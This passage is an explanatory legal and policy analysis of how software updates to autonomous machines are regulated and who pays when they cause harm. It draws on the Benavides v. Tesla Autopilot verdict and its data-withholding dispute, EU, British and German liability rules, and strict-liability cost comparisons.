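| EU Machinery Regulation | It is a "substantial modification" | Whoever makes the change |
| US medical-device rules | It could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and no pre-agreed plan covers it | The maker, whose decision the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can challenge |

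Under UN Regulation No. 156, a carmaker must keep a record of which software versions belong to which approvals. It needs new approval for an update that changes how an approved lane-keeping system brakes, but not for an update to the music player. For the braking update, the authority may extend the existing approval or require new tests. Retraining is harder to classify, because engineers who intend to improve the recognition of cones may also change braking without knowing it. The carmaker has to test for such effects before it can classify the update.

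Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine is a substantial modification only if it is made after the machine is on the market or in service, the maker did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

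Suppose a factory owner retrains a robot arm's model to move heavier parts faster. The arm now needs more distance to stop, so the owner has to add a second laser scanner and connect it to the safety controls. If the maker had not planned for this, the change probably counts as substantial. The owner then takes on the maker's legal duties for the affected machinery, including assessing its conformity. If the existing scanner still stops the arm in time, the retraining would not count as substantial, even if the arm moves very differently.

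The rule that changes the maker foresaw are not substantial modifications makes sense when a simple safety filter protects people, but it works less well when the learned model is itself the protection. A planned update that made a camera system worse at detecting people would increase the risk without counting as a substantial modification. Catching the problem would depend on other duties, including the duty to cover a machine's intended evolution in the risk assessment.

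The FDA handles planned changes more explicitly. A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to market a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

For example, a surgical robot might use a learned model to recognise blood vessels and stop an instrument before it cuts one. The plan could allow retraining on images from more hospitals if the new version misses no more vessels than the old one on a test set kept separate from the training data. Using the model on a different organ would probably fall outside the plan and need a new application.

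The FDA's approach suits learned models best of these, because a regulator examines the tests before anyone knows the results. Its weakness is that the plan must predict which changes will be needed. Waymo could have planned to improve its predictions of other road users. But the plan would probably have missed a conflict with the feature that clears the way for buses, unless its test protocol included stopped school buses for every release, whatever the release was meant to change.

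### Do frequent updates make machines safer?

The main argument for frequent updates is speed. Waymo corrected all 3,067 cars in under two weeks, whereas owners of ordinary cars may take months to visit a dealer after a recall, and some never do. An update can also apply the lesson from one car's mistake to the whole fleet, which does not happen when one human driver learns from a near miss. If a rule had required months of assessment before each update, the cars would have kept driving past stopped school buses during that time.

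However, an update introduced the school-bus fault. Each release also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, and it is hard to measure by how much when engineers change several things at once. Waymo released its November 2025 correction with other improvements to how its cars behave around school buses, so a later fall in the number of illegal passes would not show which change was responsible.

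Companies limit the damage by updating a few cars first, but this also makes a rare fault harder to find. If a fault appears on average once in 500,000 miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week has a 95% chance of encountering it within about five days. If only 5% of the cars have the new version, reaching the same chance takes 15 weeks. The school-bus fault fits this pattern, since the first known event came about a week after the August release had reached most of the fleet.

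A company can therefore justify releasing an urgent correction quickly when the old version is known to be dangerous, especially if it can narrow the operating domain while it tests, as Waymo did after the flood. A routine improvement can wait for more evidence, because only the existing version has a track record.

Engineers can gather that evidence by running the new version silently in cars that still follow the old one and recording where the two disagree. If every car had compared the August release with its predecessor in this way, some would probably have recorded cases where the new version would have driven on while the old one stayed behind the bus. Engineers could then have found the fault without any car passing a child. The method cannot show what would have happened next, because the car never carries out the new version's choice. It may also flag thousands of harmless differences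 for each dangerous one, and someone has to sort through them.

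## Who pays when a machine causes harm

Recalls and permit restrictions protect people from future injuries on the road, but they don't compensate someone a machine has already hurt. That person has to claim against one or more of the people and companies behind the machine. Whom to claim against depends on the machine's level of autonomy, even when the injury is the same.

### One collision, three kinds of car

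Suppose a learned model controlling a car misreads traffic cones at night. The car steers between them into a closed lane and breaks both of a road worker's legs. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $300,000 each, and a jury values her pain at $400,000, so her losses total $1 million.

If the car had a Level 2 system, the driver had to watch the road, so the simplest claim is that the driver was negligent. The worker may also claim that the maker designed the car badly, for example because its driver monitor allowed the system to stay on while the driver looked at a phone.

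The driver of a Level 3 car may have been watching a film, as the system permitted. If the car never signalled the driver to take over and showed no obvious fault, the driver was not careless, and the worker's claim is mainly against the maker. If the car signalled in good time and the driver slept through it, the driver and the maker may both have to pay.

If the car was a driverless taxi, the worker would claim against the company that runs it, and against the maker or the software supplier if those are separate companies. If a remote assistant carelessly approved the car's path, the taxi company would pay under vicarious liability, the rule that employers answer for wrongs their staff commit at work.

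| Possible payer | Level 2 car | Level 3 car | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the car | Negligence, for not watching the road | Negligence, but only for ignoring a request or an obvious fault | None |
| Operator | Vicarious liability, if the driver was at work | Vicarious liability, if the driver was at work | Negligence in choosing routes, maintenance or staffing; vicarious liability for remote assistants |
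| Maker | Defective monitoring, operating limits or warnings | Defective driving, or a request that came too late | Defective driving |
| Software supplier | Negligence or a defective component | Negligence or a defective component | Negligence or a defective component |
| Insurer | Pays for the driver, up to the policy's limit | Pays for whichever insured party is liable | Pays for the taxi company |
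| Worker's own employer | Workers' compensation | Workers' compensation | Workers' compensation |

The rule for dividing damages can matter as much as the legal theory. Suppose the worker in the Level 2 case lost $1 million, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the driver and 40% on the maker. In Florida and many other American states, each pays only its own share. If the driver has $100,000 of insurance and no savings, the worker collects $500,000, of which $400,000 comes from the maker. Under joint and several liability, which some states use, she could collect the whole $1 million from the maker and leave it to pursue the driver.

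### Negligence and the Hand test

To prove negligence, the worker has to identify a precaution that a careful person or company would have taken. In 1947 Learned Hand, an American appeals judge, had to decide whether the owner of a runaway barge should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

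B < P × L

Suppose a taxi company could buy a live feed of lane closures for $400,000 a year. It has 4,000 cars, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of hitting a road worker in a closed lane, so the fleet would hit someone about once every five years. If each accident costs $5 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year. The feed would prevent three-quarters of these accidents, saving an expected $750,000 a year. That is more than the feed costs, so the company would be careless to go without it. If the company had only 1,000 cars, the feed would save $187,500 a year, and going without it would be reasonable.

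Juries rarely do this calculation. They usually hear arguments about what a reasonable company would have done, partly because nobody can reliably measure the probability that a learned model will make a rare mistake. What a company ought to know also changes. A company might fairly have thought the risk of its cars driving into closed freeway lanes was tiny before Waymo's cars did so 13 times in the spring of 2026, but not afterwards.

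Negligence law weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent. This test is easy to apply to a driver, because watching the road takes almost no effort. If a company took every worthwhile precaution, an injured worker has no negligence claim against it and would have to rely on product liability.

### The crash in Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the best-known American test of these theories for a car that a driver must supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's Level 2 system. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what happened next.

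Autopilot limited itself to 45 mph on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and its emergency brakes did not engage. Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, some 46 metres away, and showed only a visual alert. The Tesla ran through the junction and pushed the Tahoe into a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

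McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds. He knew it was his job to stop at signs, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off after repeated warnings about inattention, including one earlier on that trip. He could clear a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive.

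The victims' side said that Tesla's system encouraged drivers to stop watching the road and that Tesla let them use it where it did not work. Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had overridden the car's speed control, that Tesla's warnings were extensive, and that distracted drivers also run that stop sign without Autopilot. The victims' own experts agreed that he might have reached for his phone in any car.

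In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled on which claims a jury could hear. She rejected the argument that McGee had to be the only cause, because under Florida law an injury can have several causes as long as each is substantial.

### Design defects and learned behaviour

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable danger, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Under either test, jurors have to judge the design by the state of knowledge at the time of manufacture.

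The victims proposed three alternatives. Tesla could have used geofencing, which blocks a feature on unsuitable roads. It could have watched drivers with a camera, or made the car brake automatically for hazards outside its lane.

A coalition of business groups argues against all three in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). It says that none was standard in 2019 and that buyers would not expect a car to override a driver who is pressing the accelerator. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane might also brake unnecessarily and cause a crash behind it.

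The objection to extra braking is reasonable. The case against geofencing is weaker, because a car that lowered its speed limit off the highway could evidently tell roughly what kind of road it was on. Cadillac had also sold a hands-free system since 2017 that monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, though few cars had this technology.

None of the three alternatives required the victims to show what was wrong inside a learned model. A victim who challenges the learned behaviour itself has more to prove. The road worker would need an expert to show that the model tends to misread cones in such scenes and to propose a change, such as more training images of work zones. The expert would also have to show that the retrained model would have stayed out of the lane without driving worse elsewhere, which could take a lot of simulation. The worker could more easily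 argue that the maker should have added a lower speed limit, a map of closures or a safety filter that treats a line of cones as a wall.

A consumer-expectations claim may be simpler over a driverless taxi, because most people expect a taxi to stay out of a closed lane. The test is less helpful for a machine few people know, such as a humanoid factory robot.

The victims also argued that a mistake by artificial intelligence was a manufacturing defect, which would have spared them from proposing a better design. Judge Bloom rejected this because a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in one item, such as a badly welded joint, and nobody had evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from what Tesla meant to build. A frozen model is the same in every car, so a claim about its behaviour will usually be about design. A misaligned camera in one car could still be a manufacturing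 defect, even if the crash looked like a mistake by the model.

### Warnings and marketing

A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, unless the danger is obvious or the user already knows about it. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous not to watch the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida answered that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious to a buyer. Tesla's own surveys had found that many consumers thought the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

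The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention death or injury, so the court treated them as instructions, not adequate warnings. The owner's manual was much clearer, but McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat a claim about its contents. The victims argued that Tesla had made the manual hard to reach by putting it on the touchscreen, so Judge Bloom left that question to the jury.

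Warnings are poorly suited to learned behaviour. A maker can warn that a model struggles in low sun if tests have shown this, but it cannot warn of an error that nobody has discovered. A general warning that the system may do anything is accurate but gives a driver little to act on. In a driverless taxi there may be nobody to warn, and a warning in the manual would not have reached the road worker.

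People can also sue over misleading marketing, but usually only if they relied on what the company said. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not relied on Tesla's advertising, so Judge Bloom dismissed their negligent misrepresentation claim. The marketing still helped their other claims because it was relevant to what an ordinary buyer would expect and whether the danger was obvious. One Tesla commercial said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

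A driver's family is better placed to bring a misrepresentation claim. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California in 2023 when his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck blocking a freeway. His family's misrepresentation claims survived Tesla's attempt to dismiss them, and the judge called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*.

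### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Compensation came to about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* divides that share into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, a total of $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

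McGee had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. Florida makes each party pay only its own share of the damages, so the victims could not recover McGee's 67%, about $86 million, from Tesla.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In November it was still asking the court to throw out the award, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims reply that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

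Much of the award depends on whether the court compares punitive damages with all the compensation or only with Tesla's share. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times compensation. The $200 million punitive award is about 1.6 times the full $129 million in compensation, which is within the limit, but about 4.7 times Tesla's share. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued for using only its share, and also that the US Constitution bars punitive damages larger than compensation. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, at least apply the three-times limit to Tesla's share.

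| Possible result of the appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Limit of one times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
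| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

The court could also order a new trial. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment when the driver was mainly at fault. But punitive damages depend on how bad the company's own conduct was, not on who was mainly at fault. Tesla's better argument is that its car met the industry standards of 2019, which the business groups say rules out punitive damages under Florida law.

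### Settlements, and how far one verdict reaches

Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits in the six months after the verdict, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. It settled the Mendoza case less than two months before the trial was due to start in October 2026. Earlier that year it had settled with the daughter of Johna Story, 71. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving killed Story on an Arizona highway in 2023 while she was directing traffic around an earlier crash. The suit named both Tesla and the driver. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) calls Story's death the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

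The terms of the Mendoza and Story settlements are secret, so outsiders can learn little from them about who was to blame. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would expose internal documents, or because legal fees would exceed the claim. Tesla had settled cases before the Benavides verdict, so the verdict may have hastened these settlements rather than caused them.

The verdict is a finding about one crash under Florida law and does not bind other juries. A jury in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash cleared Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in that earlier case had been drinking and that the people suing were not bystanders. The jury in the Florida case did not have to decide whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents, and a system could save lives overall and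 still have a badly designed monitor. The 33% is a judgement about relative blame in the Key Largo crash, so it would be a mistake to use it as a standard share for makers of Level 2 cars. It has even less bearing on a driverless taxi, which has no driver to bear the other 67%.

### The new European rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 sets the EU's product liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. An injured person must show a defect, a loss and a causal link between them, but need not show carelessness. The losses covered include death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. A road worker whose legs were injured by a defective machine could claim for those injuries, but her employer could not use the Directive to claim for a flattened generator that it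 used only for business.

The new rules explicitly treat software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that trains a driving model for a carmaker can therefore be liable alongside the carmaker if the model makes the car defective. A robotaxi company can be liable even if it never sells its cars, because using them commercially for the first time counts as putting them into service.

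A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, its instructions, the relevant safety rules and any recall. They must also consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If a tractor adapts to one farm and learns to cut a corner too close to a footpath, the maker cannot defend itself simply by saying that nobody programmed it to do so. The Directive's preamble states that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

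Under the old rules, a maker could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from something within the maker's control, including:

- a software update;
- a missing update that the product needed to stay safe;
- a connected service, such as a feed of traffic data.

Suppose a maker sells a warehouse robot in 2027 and updates its decision model in 2029, and the new model no longer recognises people lying down. The maker can still be liable for resulting harm, even though the robot was safe when it left the factory. If the maker supplied a correction and the owner never installed it, that failure is outside the maker's control. Releasing a better version later does not by itself make the old one defective.

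A maker can still use the state-of-the-art defence by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the best scientific and technical knowledge available anywhere. Showing that its own engineers did not know is not enough. For a product that the maker still controls, the relevant period extends past the sale, so a company that updates its fleet every month cannot rely on what people knew when it built the cars. The defence seems hard to use for learned models, because they are known to fail sometimes in unfamiliar scenes, and a simulation that could have reproduced the scene is evidence that the defect was discoverable. A maker might reply that no one can run every simulation, but courts have yet to rule on that argument. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances, and Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it under the old rules.

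Under the Directive, another driver's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. If the Directive had applied in Key Largo, a defect that partly caused the crash would have made Tesla liable for all the victims' compensation, though Tesla could have sought a contribution from McGee. But European courts award far less than American juries for comparable injuries, and the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

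Governments had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. They have little freedom over its content. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its 1989 product liability law. The bill drops the €85 million cap on a maker's liability for injuries, because the Directive does not allow one. If a country is late, the Directive does not directly bind private companies there. Judges would have to apply the existing statute, interpreting it as far as they can to fit the new rules. The road worker's claim against a software supplier might then be weaker for a time.

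### Britain's insurers and Germany's keepers

Product claims are slow, so Britain and Germany let crash victims make an easier claim first. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim need not prove that anyone was careless or the software was defective, but receives less if their own carelessness contributed to the accident. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

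The person behind the wheel can also claim, unless the accident happened solely because they carelessly let the car drive itself when it shouldn't have. An insurer may refuse to pay a policyholder who altered the software without permission or skipped an update they should have known was critical to safety, but it still has to pay the worker.

The scheme applies only to vehicles that legally count as automated. For a Level 2 car, the worker would bring an ordinary negligence claim against the driver. Britain's authorisation rules are still unfinished, so there is almost no experience of how well insurers recover payouts from manufacturers. Recovery may be awkward because Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether software supplied by itself is a product.

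Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries that arise from its operation, unless something like a natural disaster caused them. The keeper is normally the person or company that uses the vehicle at its own expense. Liability does not depend on how careful the keeper was or how autonomous the vehicle is, so the worker's claim is the same in all three versions of her accident. The keeper must have insurance, and the worker can claim directly from the insurer, which may then seek compensation from the maker if the vehicle was defective.

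Keeper liability is capped at €5 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm. To get more, a victim has to prove fault or use another law. The rule generally exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour, but a 2021 amendment removed this exemption for vehicles driving autonomously. Keeper liability does not cover a driver injured while operating the car, but Britain's rule for automated vehicles can.

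| | Who pays first | What the worker must show | Who may bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Each party at fault, for its own share | Negligence or a defect | The same parties |
| Britain, automated vehicle | The vehicle's insurer | The vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | The maker or another liable party |
| Germany | The keeper or its insurer | The injury arose from the vehicle's operation | The maker, if there was a defect |
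| EU Directive | The maker | A defect that caused the injury | The maker, or others who share the blame |

Under the British and German schemes, the difficult argument about the learned model falls to an insurer, which has lawyers, engineers and many similar claims to compare, rather than to the injured person. The insurer still has to make that argument to recover the cost from the company that trained the model.

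### Injured workers

The road worker was hurt on the job, so in the United States she would probably first claim workers' compensation through her employer. This state-regulated insurance pays for injuries at work, whoever was to blame. It usually covers medical costs and about two-thirds of lost wages, but pays nothing for pain. She would receive the $300,000 for treatment and $200,000 for wages, half of her total loss.

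She can then sue the taxi company or the maker for the full $1 million. If she wins, the compensation insurer generally takes back its $500,000, and she keeps the rest, less her lawyers' fees. If she cannot prove negligence or a defect, she gets only the insurer's $500,000, so a stricter liability rule for machines would be worth up to $500,000 to her.

In exchange for guaranteed workers' compensation, most American workers lose the right to sue their employers for carelessness. Suppose a factory switches off a robot's laser scanner to speed up production, and the arm crushes a worker's hand. The employer made the worst decision, but the worker usually cannot sue it unless she can show something close to intentional harm. Her lawyer will look for a claim against the robot's maker or the firm that installed it. Either can argue, and may well succeed in arguing, that the arm was safe until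 the factory disabled the scanner. Lawsuits then put pressure on the company with less control over the danger, although higher insurance premiums and safety inspections still put some on the employer.

German workers also claim from a statutory accident insurer and can seldom sue the employer. British workers can sue for negligence, and employers must carry insurance for such claims. Under a 1969 British statute, if a worker is injured by a defect in equipment that the employer provided, and the defect was someone else's fault, the law treats the employer as negligent too. The worker can then sue her employer and leave it to pursue a robot maker abroad. She must still show that someone was at fault, which is again difficult when careful engineers trained the model.

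### Should the company pay for everything?

Some lawyers and legislators would go further and make the company behind an autonomous machine pay for all the harm the machine causes, with no need to prove a defect. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a version of this that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission instead revised the product rules and proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier. In 2025 it decided to withdraw that directive.

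Supporters of strict liability argue that victims should not have to prove what went wrong inside a learned model, and that the company is best placed to prevent accidents and spread their cost over every ride. Strict liability also affects how much a company uses its machines. Under negligence, a taxi company that takes all reasonable care pays nothing for the injuries that still occur, so it has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to run in fog. Under strict liability, it pays for every injury, so it has to weigh the fares from foggy nights against the likely claims.

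Opponents of liability without fault argue that it would raise the cost of machines that are safer than people. A human driver generally pays only when careless, and in a collision between two cars, often only one driver was careless. If a machine's insurer had to pay after every collision, the machine could cost more to insure than a worse human driver.

A rough calculation shows when that would happen. It assumes that an average injury crash costs $50,000 and that human drivers are liable in half of theirs. It uses the crash rates that Waymo publishes for itself and for human drivers in the cities it serves.

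| | Injury crashes per million miles | Cost of the injuries per mile | Liability cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, liable for half | 3.77 | 18.9 cents | 9.4 cents |
| Machine 20% safer, liable for all | 3.02 | 15.1 cents | 15.1 cents |
| Machine with half the crashes, liable for all | 1.89 | 9.4 cents | 9.4 cents |
| Waymo's record, liable for all | 0.67 | 3.4 cents | 3.4 cents |

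On these assumptions, strict liability would not hold back a fleet with Waymo's record, but it would penalise a company whose machines were only slightly safer than human drivers. Supporters may welcome that, since it gives companies a reason to wait until their machines are much better. The harm from waiting falls on the people whom human drivers injure in the meantime. Lawmakers could remove much of the distortion by applying the same rule to human-driven cars, as German keeper liability largely does.

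Even a rule covering all harm a machine causes must limit what counts as caused by the machine. For example, few people would make a taxi company pay a drunk driver who hit its parked car.

The Benavides appeal involves the same dispute, although the law there already requires a defect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies call the verdict an "innovation tax". They argue that Tesla added one safety feature and the jury punished it for not adding more, so other manufacturers will add none. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability and punitive damages encourage companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an interest in the outcome. The fear that manufacturers will drop driver assistance seems exaggerated, because the feature sells cars and the alternatives the victims proposed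 would have limited it, not removed it. The stronger objection is to large, unpredictable punitive awards, because a company can plan for a known cost per mile but not for an unexpected $200 million award.

Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again.

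Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a compromise in which courts would treat the automated system as if it were a human driver. If a person who drove the same way would have been negligent, the company would pay. The road worker would only have to show that a careful driver would have stayed out of the closed lane, not why the model entered it. The company would not pay for crashes that a careful human could not have avoided. The approach works best for driving, where courts can compare the system's behavior with a century of human conduct. It would be harder to apply to a robot arm that moves faster than any person could, or to a machine doing a job that no human has done.

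## Records and proof after an accident

Under the rule that Koopman and Widen propose, the road worker would not have to explain why the model entered the closed lane. She would still have to show what the car did and what was in front of it, and most of that evidence is stored in the car's memory or on a company's servers. In the Benavides case, Tesla told the victims for months that it did not have the most important file.

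### What an investigator needs

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | What could the machine have detected? |
| Model version, map and settings | Which software made the choice? |
| Proposed and executed commands | What did the model ask for, and what did the machine do? |
| Safety-filter actions | Which command did the filter change, and under which rule? |
| Alerts, with wording and time | What did the machine tell the person, and when? |
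| Human inputs | Did anyone steer, brake, accelerate or press stop? |
| Remote messages | What did the machine ask, what did the assistant see, and what was the answer? |

The entries also need a common clock. If the remote centre's clock runs two seconds behind the car's, an answer that came too late can appear to have come in time.

Suppose a driverless taxi travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) hits a worker in a closed lane. The last column describes the impression an investigator would get if one entry were missing.

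| Seconds before impact | Full record | Impression without this entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Cameras record cones across the lane, and the car asks a remote assistant whether the lane is open | The software missed the cones |
| 8 | The assistant answers "yes" | The model chose the closed lane by itself |
| 3 | Lidar picks up the worker 39 metres ahead | Nothing detected the worker until 15 metres, so the crash was unavoidable |
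| 1.4 | The model proposes to hold its speed, and the safety filter orders full braking | The model reacted properly |
| 0 | The car hits the worker at about 6.7 m/s (15 mph) | |

A car braking at 6 m/s² from that speed stops in about 19 metres. The lidar entry shows that the taxi had room to stop, while the model's list of detected objects suggests that it had none. Without the assistant's answer, the blame shifts from the assistant's employer to the maker of the model. If one company is both, the worker sues that company either way, but without the answer she has to prove a defect instead of carelessness.

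Investigators also need to know which model version the taxi was running during the accident. If they test a release from the following month and it brakes in time, they may wrongly conclude that the taxi's software could have handled the scene.

### The missing file in the Benavides case

After a crash, a Tesla packs its camera video and other driving data into one file, a "snapshot", and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an augmented video, which shows what the system detected and planned.

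According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the victims' lawyers began asking for the crash data and augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found the forward-camera videos and some logs but said it had no snapshot. In August 2024 the lawyers obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Judge Bloom found that Tesla had possessed it "all along".

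Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly found the data within minutes on a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. He had opposed Tesla's suggestion to switch the computer on, because starting it could have destroyed evidence.

The victims' lawyers alleged a cover-up. They said that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the company's servers, and that Tesla had steered the police away from it and later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat Autopilot as defective without a trial on that point.

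Some testimony supports parts of this account. The police investigator, David Riso, said that a Tesla lawyer told him a subpoena was unnecessary and dictated what his letter should request, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025). A Tesla technician swore that he had not switched on the Autopilot computer during the police visit in 2019, but Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence against it. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy.

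Tesla says it searched its servers by the car's identification numbers, found nothing and concluded in good faith that the car had never sent the file. Its lawyer Joel Smith called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a bulk deletion that removed the index entries but left the files would explain both the manager's testimony and the failed search. No court has found that this happened.

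In her April 2025 ruling, three months before the trial, Judge Bloom called Tesla's failure negligent but was not persuaded that the company had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. Because the victims now had everything in time for trial, she refused their requests but ordered Tesla to reimburse the costs of obtaining and analysing the data. Electrek, which says Tesla lied, dates the company's admission to May 2025, but her April order already records it.

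### What the data showed

In the augmented video, the Tesla detects a parked vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path through the vehicle. At 62 mph, it covered 170 feet in less than two seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² from 170 feet away would have cut its speed at impact from 62 mph to about 27 mph.

The victims' lawyers also claimed that Tesla's radar had detected the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet away. At the same braking rate, the car needed about 210 feet to stop, so an earlier response could have prevented the crash. But a radar echo does not prove that the software recognised a car, because signs and bridges also reflect radar.

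Smith told the jury that the video helped Tesla because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The victims' lawyers stressed that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver, McGee. Both points can be true, and the jury divided the fault between McGee and Tesla.

Accounts of the alerts conflict. Tesla counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds in its post-trial motion. Electrek says the data contained no "Take Over Immediately" alert, while News Anyway says one flashed in the final seconds. News Anyway's version fits better with the court's earlier summary, in which a visual alert appeared as Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact. A reminder to hold the wheel does not warn the driver that the road is ending.

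Tesla wanted a new trial partly because of the data dispute. During the trial, Judge Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the victims' lawyers argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. Tesla's objection is reasonable, because its handling of a file in 2019 could not change the car's design, and the judge had already found no deliberate concealment. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

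In October 2025 a Florida state judge was harsher, sanctioning Tesla in a separate fatal-crash case over vehicle-testing documents that it had finally supplied in a "virtually useless" format (Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*). The judge found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" (order quoted in CleanTechnica (2025)).

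Future victims may not be able to recover data as the Benavides lawyers did. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### What machines must record

The data recorder that UN Regulation No. 185 requires is for monitoring safety and investigating incidents, according to Chen and Hynd's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs reports that in spring 2026 the working group made it mandatory to record images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it.

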